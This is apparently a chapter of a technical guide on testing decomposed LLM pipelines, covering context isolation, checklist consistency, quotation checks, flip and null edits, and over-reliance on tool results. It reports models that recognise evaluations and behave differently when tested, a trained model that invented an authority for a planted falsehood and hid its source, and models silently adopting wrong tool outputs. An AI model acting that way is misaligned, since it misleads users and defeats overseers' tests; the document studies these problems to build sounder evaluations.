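Suppose the placebo leaf receives the paper's title, a list of the arms, an earlier step's verdict and the methods section. The developer first removes the methods section and compares the leaf's accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer. If the leaf does better, something else in the prompt is helping it. The developer can find out what by removing the other pieces one at a time. On Windisch's cancer trials, the title revealed much more about the answer than the DOI did, so the developer should start with the title.

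It is easy to overlook titles when editing a call's input. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) changed values in retrieved passages to identify answers that came from memory. At first it edited only the body of each passage, so a text about 2029 could still be titled "2016 Summer Olympics". In 31% to 95% of the cases it had attributed to memory, the true value was still visible in a title or in the question. Fixing this roughly halved its estimates of how often answers came from memory.

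Where the program removes a cue also matters. *HALLMARK* tests tools that verify citations, and its entries include web addresses that a tool could open instead of checking the citation itself. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the software hid the address when it passed an entry to a tool, but one script read the files directly and skipped that step. The effect was small, with 7 exposed entries out of 1,119 in the worst-affected result. The software now removes the address when it first builds the entry, which is also the safer point at which to remove a title.

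### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

The most thorough way to remove cues is to start each leaf with an empty context. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions with a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. The paper compared ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning with two forms of decomposition. In the first, the model wrote sub-questions and answered them in one continuous context. In the second, called factored decomposition, the model answered each sub-question in a new context without the original question, and a final call received the original question and all the sub-answers.

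| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Accuracy lost when every example in the prompt had the answer A | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | −2.1 points (a gain) |
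| Average of the two losses | 11.3 points | 16.0 points | 3.6 points |

Writing the reasoning as sub-questions in a single context accounted for most of the rise from 9.6% to 33.6%, bringing the figure to 28.7% without isolation. For the user's suggestion, however, isolation accounted for all of the improvement, since decomposition in a single context did worse than ordinary reasoning. Some of the remaining 9.2-point loss probably arose in the final call, whose input still included the suggestion.

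Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, describe isolation mathematically. Let *x* be the full record of a run so far, Π(*x*) the part that the program shows to the current call, and *g* the rule the model applies to what it sees. The output is then

*g*(Π(*x*)),

so nothing outside Π(*x*) can affect it. A model that reads the whole record can learn a shortcut instead, such as copying an earlier value that happened to equal the final answer in its training examples. In their experiments with small trained models, full records worked as well as isolated contexts given enough training data of the same kind. On runs only modestly longer than those in training, the full-record models failed while the isolated ones stayed accurate.

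The formula also shows the limit of isolation, because everything the model learned is inside *g*. One of Radhakrishnan's questions was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. An isolated call was asked only when The Shins formed. It had no document, so its answer, 1996, came from memory. Isolation kept a user's suggestion out of the call but didn't stop the model from answering from its prior.

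Nobody appears to have repeated the bias tests on models from 2025 or 2026, but *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how isolation affects accuracy when GPT-5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models answer without documents. Isolating the sub-questions lowered accuracy in 16 of 18 combinations of model and question set, by up to 7.8 points, and raised it by at most 2.4 points. The researchers had checked every decomposition by hand, so bad sub-questions do not explain the losses. Smaller models mostly became more accurate, by more than 20 points in some cases.

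A call that checks another call's work also needs isolation, because an earlier verdict can bias it toward the same answer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes hiding only the conversation that produced a draft from also hiding the original request. Hiding the request removes more cues, but then the checker can't tell whether the draft answers the question.

An isolated leaf also depends on the previous call to pass the text on unchanged. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) altered a year in each of 176 biographies, then asked a 7-billion-parameter model to split them into single claims. When instructed to correct any wrong facts, the model produced claims that contradicted the biography from its own memory 4.3% of the time. Under five other instructions, including one to use only the passage, the rate was 0.2% to 0.5%, and many of those cases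 were labeling errors. A leaf that reads such a claim can follow it perfectly and still be wrong about the source. Where possible, a program should therefore pass its leaves the original text instead of another call's version of it.

### When a fixed rule turns a checklist into a verdict

Many programs ask a model to fill in a checklist before giving a verdict, so that a person can correct an item and get a corrected verdict. This works only if the verdict depends on the checklist. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence in *Breaking the Chain*, using tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the answer, so every edit has one known correct answer.

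In the chemistry task, the model marks up to eight statements about a student's answer as true or false, and the grade is the number marked true. For one answer about silicon, Qwen3-8B marked seven statements true and gave a 7. The researchers changed one of the seven to false, presented the edited checklist as the model's own, and asked for the grade again. The model correctly gave a 6.

Write *m* for the model's intermediate result, *y* for its answer and *C* for the fixed rule. After an edit, these become *m*\* and *y*\*. The two consistency scores and the gap are:

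- self-consistency = the share of cases where *y* = *C*(*m*)
- strong consistency = the share where *y* = *C*(*m*) and also *y*\* = *C*(*m*\*)
- gap = self-consistency − strong consistency

A large gap means answers often match the model's own checklist but not an edited one. The table shows averages for the eleven models with up to 70 billion parameters, including how often they followed the edited checklist.

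| Task | Intermediate result | Self-consistency | Followed the edited version | Strong consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True-or-false checklist | 61% | 55% | 43% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 72% | 58% | 49% |
| Checking claims against a table | A database-style query | 26% | 46% | 19% |
| Predicting a program's output | Record of each variable's value | 44% | 32% | 23% |

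The gap was 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks and 7 points on the table task. The smaller gap on the table task is not reassuring, because the models' answers rarely matched the results of even their own queries, so consistency was already low and could not fall much further.

Random errors can also account for part of the larger gaps. A model that applies the rule correctly on a random 70% of attempts would be right both times in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, a gap of 21 points even if it never ignored an edit. Comparing self-consistency with the next column avoids this problem and gives smaller drops of 6, 14 and 12 points on the three tasks with large gaps.

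The program task gives the clearest sign that models were bypassing the intermediate result. One function adds 1 to its input and doubles the sum, so an input of 3 gives 4 and then 8. If the recorded 4 is changed to 7, an answer based on the record would be 14. But the function was still in the prompt, and a model that is good at code can use it to compute 8, which is the function's correct output. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave answers that matched its own record 74% of the time but matched the edited record only 17% of the time. A developer who wants the answer to depend on the record has to keep the function out of the last step.

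### Correcting an item is harder than corrupting one

The researchers edited the model's intermediate results, introducing errors into correct ones and replacing wrong ones with the correct result. Models generally followed the errors more often than the corrections, especially in chemistry grading and the table task, so fixing a checklist may not fix the verdict.

The result is also a little surprising, because a model can pass a correction test by ignoring the checklist and solving the original problem. Part of the explanation may be that corrections applied only to cases the model had already got wrong, which were probably harder. The experiment does not separate the effect of the case's difficulty from the effect of the edit's direction.

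### Stronger prompts, preference training and a tool

Somov and colleagues tried three ways to make answers follow the intermediate result. One was a stronger prompt, the most forceful version of which called the checklist "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". Another was preference training, which trained the model to prefer an answer that follows the edit over one that keeps the old verdict. The table shows strong consistency for the two models that received both.

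| Model and method | Chemistry | Factual claims | Table | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard prompt | 52% | 31% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, strongest prompt | 63% | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, preference training | 73% | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard prompt | 27% | 26% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, strongest prompt | 17% | 35% | 9% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference training | 29% | 29% | 18% | 34% |

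The prompt helped in some cases and hurt in others. Training helped more reliably, but accuracy and self-consistency alone would overstate its success on factual claims. Qwen's accuracy on these claims rose from 63% to 92% and its self-consistency from 72% to 93%, while its strong consistency fell from 31% to 29%. Training a model to follow whatever input it receives can also make it follow bad input.

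In the third method, the model filled in the checklist and passed it to a tool, which applied the rule and computed the answer. This reduced the gap to under 3 points in most combinations of model and task. The result is less impressive than it sounds, since the model only had to copy the checklist into the tool call. But this design only needs the model to copy at that step, and even copying is unnecessary if a program reads the checklist directly.

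Consistent answers can still be wrong, though. Compared with the standard prompt, the tool lowered average accuracy from 49% to 28% on the table task, from 59% to 50% on factual claims and from 40% to 30% on programs, and raised it by one point in chemistry. When the tool computes the answer, any error in the checklist carries over to the verdict, and some small models also struggled to write a valid tool call. On factual claims, models that answered without any checklist averaged 82%, so much of the accuracy had come from answering without relying on the checklist, which the tool prevents.

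All twelve models had open weights, and the Qwen models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the exact figures may not hold for current commercial systems. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies a different test to newer models. In general-purpose models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the written reasoning steps were necessary for the answer. The tasks included judging whether a film review was positive, which hardly requires written steps, so the result is only weak evidence about checklists.

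### Rebuilding the placebo leaf

A redesigned placebo leaf answers two narrower questions instead of returning a verdict: whether the comparison group received something without an active ingredient, and whether it looked like the real treatment. For each question, the leaf returns "yes", "no" or "not stated", along with a sentence copied from the section. Code then reports a placebo if both answers are "yes", no placebo if either is "no", and "not stated" otherwise.

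| Change | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the title and any earlier verdict | The leaf loses evidence that appears only in the title | The model may recognize the trial from its methods |
| Replace the names of drugs and arms with codes | A careless replacement hides evidence, for example if "saline" becomes "Drug B" | The model may still expect most trials to use a placebo |
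| Allow "not stated" | More cases end without a verdict | The leaf can ignore evidence that is there |
| Require a quoted sentence and check it in code | The check rejects some good answers | The leaf can choose the sentence after the answer |
| Let code combine the answers | One wrong answer can decide the verdict, and unusual trials may not fit the rule | The two answers still come from a model |

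Hiding names greatly increased how often agents followed flipped biological data. Abbas and colleagues' results suggest that it should help by making the answer harder to recall. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory in 13% of cases where it could produce the value without any passage, and in 3% of cases where it could not. To limit the damage from a bad replacement, the developer can mask only the study drug and the trial's name, and leave the description of the comparison treatment unchanged.

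The "not stated" option helps mostly when evidence is missing, and it can lead models to decline questions they could have answered. Khan and Bhuyan told four models to reply "I don't know" when the retrieved passages were insufficient, and the models gave that reply on 15% to 52% of questions, though some of those replies were surely right. In the placebo program, when a call returns "not stated", the code should try another paragraph or refer the question to a person, and never count the reply as a "no".

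### Checking quotations in code

To check a quotation, a program standardizes spacing and punctuation in both texts, then searches the section for the quoted words. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), 90.12% of 5.4 million quotations about animals and plants matched their sources exactly. Some of the rest failed because the database stored quotation marks in a different form.

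Strict matching penalizes some models more than others. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts matched exactly, compared with 80% for GPT-5.4 and 42% for Mistral Small 4. Most mismatches were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases. Looser matching that allows for ellipses raised GPT-5.4 to 95%. Ellipses are risky for a leaf because they can remove a "not", so quoting whole sentences is safer.

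A genuine quotation may also fail to support the answer. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and give a quotation for every claim. Code checked each quotation's wording, and a model judged whether the quotation supported the whole claim. For claims that failed, the researchers then searched the same guideline sections for better quotations.

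| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of Opus's unsupported claims had a quotation that covered only part of the claim, but the search found full support in the guidelines for another 316 of its 658 claims. The main weakness of quotations as proof of reading is that a leaf can answer from memory and then find a quotation that supports the answer, just as the search found these quotations for claims that already existed.

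Abbas and colleagues show that judging whether a passage supports an answer reveals little about where the answer came from. After they edited the passages, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 35 answers from memory, each with a citation. None of the cited passages contained the value in the answer, so a text search would have caught all 35. A model trained to judge whether one text supports another rated these answers as better supported, on average, than answers taken from the passages. In ordinary use the text search would be less helpful, because the document usually agrees with what the model remembers. A matching word can also be irrelevant, as in an example from Wallat and colleagues where a model cites a document only because it mentions Berlin.

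Even so, a good quotation check would make the invented placebo leaf much safer. On 40 of every 100 calls, this leaf ignores the section and answers yes. In a collection where 80% of trials used a placebo, it could find a supporting sentence for 32 of those 40 calls. If the check rejects the other 8, 97% of the accepted answers are correct (89/92), although 35% of them (32/92) did not depend on the section.

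In a field where only 20% of trials use a placebo, the same leaf without a check is right 65% of the time. With the check, the program rejects 32% of the leaf's answers, and 96% of the rest are correct (0.65 / 0.68). The developer would also notice the sudden rise in rejections. The check removes most of the wrong answers, although it does not make the leaf read its input.

This calculation assumes that the check rejects every unsupported yes, which a search for matching words cannot do. A second call can judge whether the quoted sentence supports a yes if it receives only that sentence and the question, with no title, verdict or first answer. This adds one call per quotation, and the result still depends on which sentence the first call quoted. Suppose one sentence in a section states that all participants took placebo tablets for two weeks before the trial began, and the next states that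 the comparison group then received no treatment. The first sentence is genuine and complete, but a second call without the next sentence could easily accept it as evidence of a placebo group. Passing the neighboring sentences along with the quotation would prevent this particular mistake but lengthen the input.

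## How a call can pass the tests without using its input properly

A model call can change its answer correctly every time a test edits its input and still use that input badly. It may react to a single word, change its answer after any edit at all, read edited text more closely than ordinary text, or copy whatever it receives, including errors.

### A rule that looks for one word

The keyword rule that Reppert and colleagues tried on the placebo task is a good test case because its response to a given edit is easy to predict. It answers no if the paper contains a word like "open-label". Otherwise, it answers yes if the paper contains a word like "placebo" and no if it doesn't.

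The rule also had to describe each placebo, which it did by returning the first sentence containing the keyword. It classified 94% of trials correctly, but only 10% of its descriptions were right, compared with 65% for the full program. A single word is rarely enough to tell what the placebo was, though it is often enough to tell whether a trial had one.

Suppose a leaf has learned the same rule and is given a methods section describing patients who received either a drug or matching placebo tablets. The table shows how the leaf would respond to seven edits.

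| Edit | Correct answer | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the section but keep the word "placebo" | Yes | Yes |
| Describe an open trial, using the word "open-label" | No | No |
| Describe an untreated comparison group and remove the word "placebo" | No | No |
| Delete everything about the comparison group | Cannot tell | No |
| Replace "placebo" with "identical tablets without the drug" | Yes | No |
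| Describe an untreated comparison group and add that the investigators decided against a placebo | No | Yes |
| Add that all patients could join an open-label extension afterward | Yes | No |

A developer who used only the first three edits would find no fault in the leaf, and the reading-share formula would give 100%. The fourth edit reveals the rule only if the leaf is allowed to answer "cannot tell". The last three reveal it because they separate the keywords from what they usually indicate.

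These edits also need a separate score. If the rule works for 50 of 60 flips, the leaf follows 83% of them, which suggests it is mostly reliable with occasional lapses. Separate scores for each type of wording show that it follows 100% of one type and 0% of the other.

Nobody can list every shortcut in advance. For example, few people would have guessed that the noun "camera" helps to predict a contradiction between two captions. To find candidates, the developer can train a simple word-counting classifier to predict the leaf's answers. If a few words predict them almost perfectly, the developer can write edits that use those words misleadingly. The developer can also ask the leaf for the placebo's contents as well as its answer, then change lactose tablets to a saline injection in the input and check that the description changes too.

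### Answers that change after every edit

An unstable leaf can look responsive, especially on a yes-or-no question. If it first answered yes, the only other answer is no, so any change after a flip counts as a success.

Null edits catch this. Suppose a leaf changes its answer with probability *q* after any edit, whatever the edit says. On a document that it originally got right, its chance of both keeping the answer after a null edit and changing it after a flip is

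(1 − *q*) × *q*,

which is never more than 25%. A leaf that answers each edited version correctly 95% of the time passes both 90% of the time. The flips should also run in both directions, from yes to no and from no to yes, because a leaf that drifts toward "no" whenever a text looks odd will pass half of them for the wrong reason.

Comparing the output with the expected answer catches more errors when there are many possible answers. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, gave 39 models the same questions with two versions of a passage, one with the key information and one without it. A model should answer from the first and decline to answer from the second. The small model Gemma-2-2B did this on 50% of the pairs, but its answer was also right on only 28%. For the larger Gemma-4-31B, the figures were 70% and 58%. A test that recorded only whether the model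 answered or declined would have missed many wrong answers.

Extra calls can also make answers unstable. An agent that receives a message after its first attempt also gets a second attempt, which might change the answer even without the message. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* by making the same number of calls with and without the message. On a test of writing database queries, GPT-4o-mini turned 17 right answers into wrong ones when it saw the message and two when it did not. Subtracting the second count from the first estimates how many of these errors were due to the message.

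### When edited text stands out

An edit can leave traces unrelated to the answer, such as a sentence in a different style or an out-of-place detail. If those traces make a leaf read more closely, it will do better on the tests than on ordinary inputs. Suppose the faulty placebo leaf reads 60% of ordinary methods sections but 95% of clumsily edited ones. It will follow 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90% of the flips, while its accuracy on real open-label trials stays at 57%.

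*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that models that can distinguish test inputs from real ones can defeat audits based on altered inputs.

Current models are fairly good at recognizing tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

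These transcripts came from whole benchmarks and conversations, which contain many more clues than one edited paragraph. The experiment also measured only whether models can recognize a test, not whether they then act differently. But *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

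A model's output is a poor guide to whether it recognized a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes on the activations of six open models. At the best layer, every probe separated evaluation prompts from real user messages with a score above 0.7. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty test, a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The probes may partly reflect differences in topic and style between the two kinds of prompt. Even so, if a leaf's output doesn't mention an edit, that is not evidence that the leaf failed to detect it.

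Edits that contradict well-known facts are probably the easiest for a model to notice. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false statements in the instructions given to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model accepted a false statement, it almost always named the prompt as the source. When the researchers translated the model's activations into vocabulary, words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared unusually often. A flip that moves Paris to Italy may therefore reveal little about how a leaf treats a believable statement about a drug trial.

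### Making edits hard to recognize

Even a plausible edit can look like a test if the text around it does, so it is safest to put the edited section in a recorded call from ordinary use, with the same instructions, formatting and settings. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) supports this approach. OpenAI took real conversations, removed the last reply and had a newer model write a new one. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of these replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and almost 100% of traditional tests.

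Replaying a call is harder when it uses tools, because a website or file may have changed since the original call. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) traces most of its largest forecasting errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Changes in what users asked played a smaller part. A leaf that receives all its material in the prompt mostly avoids the problem of changed environments.

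The developer should then check that the edits are hard to spot. OpenAI did something similar for simulated runs of coding agents, using another model to try to tell them from real ones. At first, that model picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the simulator received the original run, the code repository and a database of earlier tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two kinds were indistinguishable.

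For a leaf, the developer can give a separate model the original and edited versions of a section in random order and ask it to pick the edited one. This is better than asking whether a single section has been tampered with, because models tend to answer yes to that kind of question, as *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) notes. If the model picks correctly in only 40 of 80 pairs, the developer can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is below 60%.

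This comparison should include null edits. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed. A model that writes all the flips may leave a recognizable style in them, so the same model should write the null edits. The style then shows only that the section was edited, not which answer is now correct. Zhang and Li took the same precaution with their biological data by passing all the files, including the unedited ones, through the same program.

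Unedited real cases provide a further check. On 20 real open-label trials, the leaf in the example above would get about 11 right, rather than the 18 expected from its flips.

### Following material that is wrong

A leaf that copies whatever it receives would do very well on all the tests so far, but in a decomposed system some of its input will be wrong. Over-dependence means following the input even when the leaf has good reason to reject it.

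Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a second model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. They changed only the part of each genuine tool result that mattered for the answer. The last column covers the cases a model had got right without the tool.

| Tool | Planted error | Adopted the error | Adopted it despite being right without the tool |
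|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summarizing model | A false main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | A number up to twice too large or too small, often with the wrong sign | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models adopted wrong answers much less often when the answers were implausible. When the search results contained an unrelated answer, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, they adopted it in 12.6% of cases. Stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted roughly half of the plausible errors in a smaller search test, and 33% to 40% of those on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

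Some of this dependence is reasonable. Many of the planted answers had once been true, and a model whose training ended months ago should usually trust a search result about who holds an office. A model also can't determine which of its remembered answers are right. The failure is clearer for facts that don't change. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II when the search results named him.

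The arithmetic results provide the best evidence that the models had good reason to reject the tool's result. In runs where two Qwen models gave the code tool's wrong result as their answer, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time, and the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted an error included a warning to the user about it.

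How the material arrives can matter as much as what it contains. Six models adopted 40.2% of wrong code results when the results came from a tool, but only 1.8% when the same results came from the user and 3.8% when they appeared under a context heading. The prompts also differed in whether the model could call the tool, so the label alone may not explain the gap. A developer should still test a leaf with its material placed where it appears in ordinary use.

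### Wrong messages from other calls

The agents in the search test could blame their only source. Gong and colleagues studied a case closer to a decomposed system, in which the receiving model gets a draft answer from another model but also has its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database layout. They tested five receiving models on five question sets.

Of 2,667 questions that a receiver could answer correctly from its evidence alone, it got 297 (11.1%) wrong when it also saw the message. In the worst combination of model and question set, the figure was 32%. In 77 of 82 changes that the researchers examined, the receiver switched to the wrong answer given in the message.

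Reversing the message's conclusion moved accuracy in the expected direction in all 11 combinations tested. A stricter version of the test changed only the final answer and one sentence stating the conclusion, leaving the rest of the reasoning as it was. This had a clear effect in four of nine combinations. A receiver that follows a conclusion even though the reasoning beside it supports a different one has the same weakness as the keyword rule.

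Relabeling the message as unverified tool output made no measurable difference, and neither did an instruction to give priority to the evidence. Deleting the messages would not be a good general solution either, because correct messages helped a lot. Suppose a detector flags messages for removal. If removing a wrong message gains *g* points of accuracy and removing a correct one loses *l*, the detector helps only when the share of its flags that are right exceeds

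*l* / (*l* + *g*).

On the database task, removing wrong messages raised the score by 10.9 points and removing correct ones lowered it by 20.7, so the detector has to be right more than about 66% of the time (20.7 / 31.6) for removal to help. On one set of multi-step questions the threshold was 94%, although the gain there came from only 16 cases.

### Misleading material compared with none

Wrong material can make an agent's answers worse than no material would. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept an agent's prompt, tools and number of steps the same and varied only what its searches returned. The table shows how closely the agent's answers to HotpotQA's multi-step questions matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

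| What the searches returned | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The requested evidence | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| No evidence | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| Text from the wrong pages | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Passages on the right topic but without the answer also reduced Qwen's score, to 9.5. When only the early searches returned the wrong text and later ones worked normally, the score recovered to 39.1.

Some of these low scores may come from refusals rather than wrong answers. An agent that read the wrong pages and declined to answer would also score close to zero, and declining would be the correct response for a leaf told to use only its document. A developer who repeats this comparison should count wrong answers and refusals separately.

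The best step after rejecting the material depends on how well the model can answer without it. GPT-4o could answer fairly well from its own knowledge, while Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.9 without evidence. Noticing bad evidence would keep Llama from being misled by it but would hardly improve its answers, so the program should search again or refer the question to a person.

### When a leaf should resist its material

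A leaf passes a flip test by following a document that contradicts its prior knowledge, but tests of over-dependence count the same behavior as a failure. The two tests conflict only if the developer hasn't decided what question the leaf should answer. If the question is what a methods section reports, the leaf should follow the section even when it appears to contain an error, but if the question is what is true, the leaf should weigh the section against all its other knowledge.

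Most leaves have the first kind of job, but they still need to resist the material when it contradicts itself, belongs to a different paper, or conflicts with stronger evidence in the same call. The reason for resisting is then visible in the prompt, so a test can require resistance without rewarding the leaf for using its memory. The separate field for suspected errors is useful here too, because a silent correction looks just like an answer from the leaf's prior.

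A test set for the placebo leaf could include these cases:

| Material | Expected answer | Expected warning |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible section about an open-label trial | No | None |
| A section describing placebo tablets, with an earlier call's verdict of "no placebo" | Yes | The verdict and the section disagree |
| A section that leaves out the comparison group, with another passage from the paper that describes its placebo | Yes | None |
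| A section that describes both placebo tablets and an untreated comparison group for the same patients | Cannot tell | The section contradicts itself |
| A section about knee surgery, when the question names azithromycin | Cannot tell | Wrong document |

The third case matters because a leaf that distrusts everything except its main section would pass the second case. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test built on the same principle. It presents each of 1,000 questions in four versions: alone, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint and with irrelevant text. The main measure is the share of questions that a model gets right alone but wrong with the misleading hint. It was 12.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 39.7% for Seed 1.8, another commercial model. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 96.0% alone, 86.1% with misleading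 hints and 98.5% with correct ones.

The same model can ignore correct documents and follow misleading ones. In *HealthContradict* (2025), a test with conflicting medical documents, Llama-3.1-8B kept a wrong answer despite a correct document in 66.5% of cases and gave up a right answer because of a misleading document in 58.7%. For Meditron3-8B, a medical model built from Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 38.3% and 31.9%. A single score for how much a model follows its documents would hide this improvement, because Meditron followed correct documents more and misleading ones less.

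### Prompts and training that reward dependence

Simple instructions help a little. When Yang and colleagues told six models to check conflicting results with further tool calls, the models adopted wrong search results 70.0% of the time, down from 75.4%, with no loss of accuracy when the results were correct. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge lowered the adoption rate further, to 67.6%, but accuracy when the results were correct fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

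Training has stronger effects, and some are undesirable. In an extreme example, Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as true, for use in safety tests. Before this training, the model acted on new false statements without naming the prompt as the source in 9% of answers to simple questions. After training on documents covering ten thousand statements, it did so in 86%. In one answer, the trained model invented an authority for the false statement and dismissed the truth as outdated.

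That model is a dangerous leaf because it no longer reveals where a claim came from, even though it does very well when judged by flips alone. Prompting can cause a milder version of this problem. According to *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), telling a model to be faithful to its task can stop it from honestly saying that it disagrees.

Teaching a leaf when to decline has side effects. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* found that adding training examples with answers made models answer more often when the evidence was missing, and adding examples of declining made them decline questions they could have answered. Mixing examples from different sources caused another problem. If all the answerable examples are about cancer trials and all the unanswerable ones are about surgery, a model can learn to decline whenever it reads about surgery. Making both kinds from the same documents, with only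 the key information changed, removes this shortcut.

Sun and colleagues had more success with balanced training. They trained two small models to prefer correct answers over those swayed by misleading hints, using equal numbers of examples with no hint, a misleading hint, a correct hint and irrelevant text. The share of right answers that misleading hints turned wrong fell from 35.0% to 16.3% in the first model and from 31.5% to 20.6% in the second, and neither model lost accuracy in the other three conditions. When they trained the second model on misleading hints alone, its accuracy with correct hints fell sharply.

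Yang's group had much less success with search results. Across three open models, training on preferred answers reduced adoption by at most 4.7 points, and where it did, accuracy on correct results fell by 1.7 points. Rewarding correct answers whether the search results were correct or corrupted increased adoption in two of the three models. This may be because a model that can solve a math problem has grounds for rejecting a wrong hint, but often has no way to tell that a search result is false.

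Training on a measure also makes it less trustworthy as a test, as Sutradhar and Roger caution about their own results. A developer who trains a leaf on flips should keep several kinds of edit out of the training data, including ones where the correct response is a warning, and test the leaf on those.
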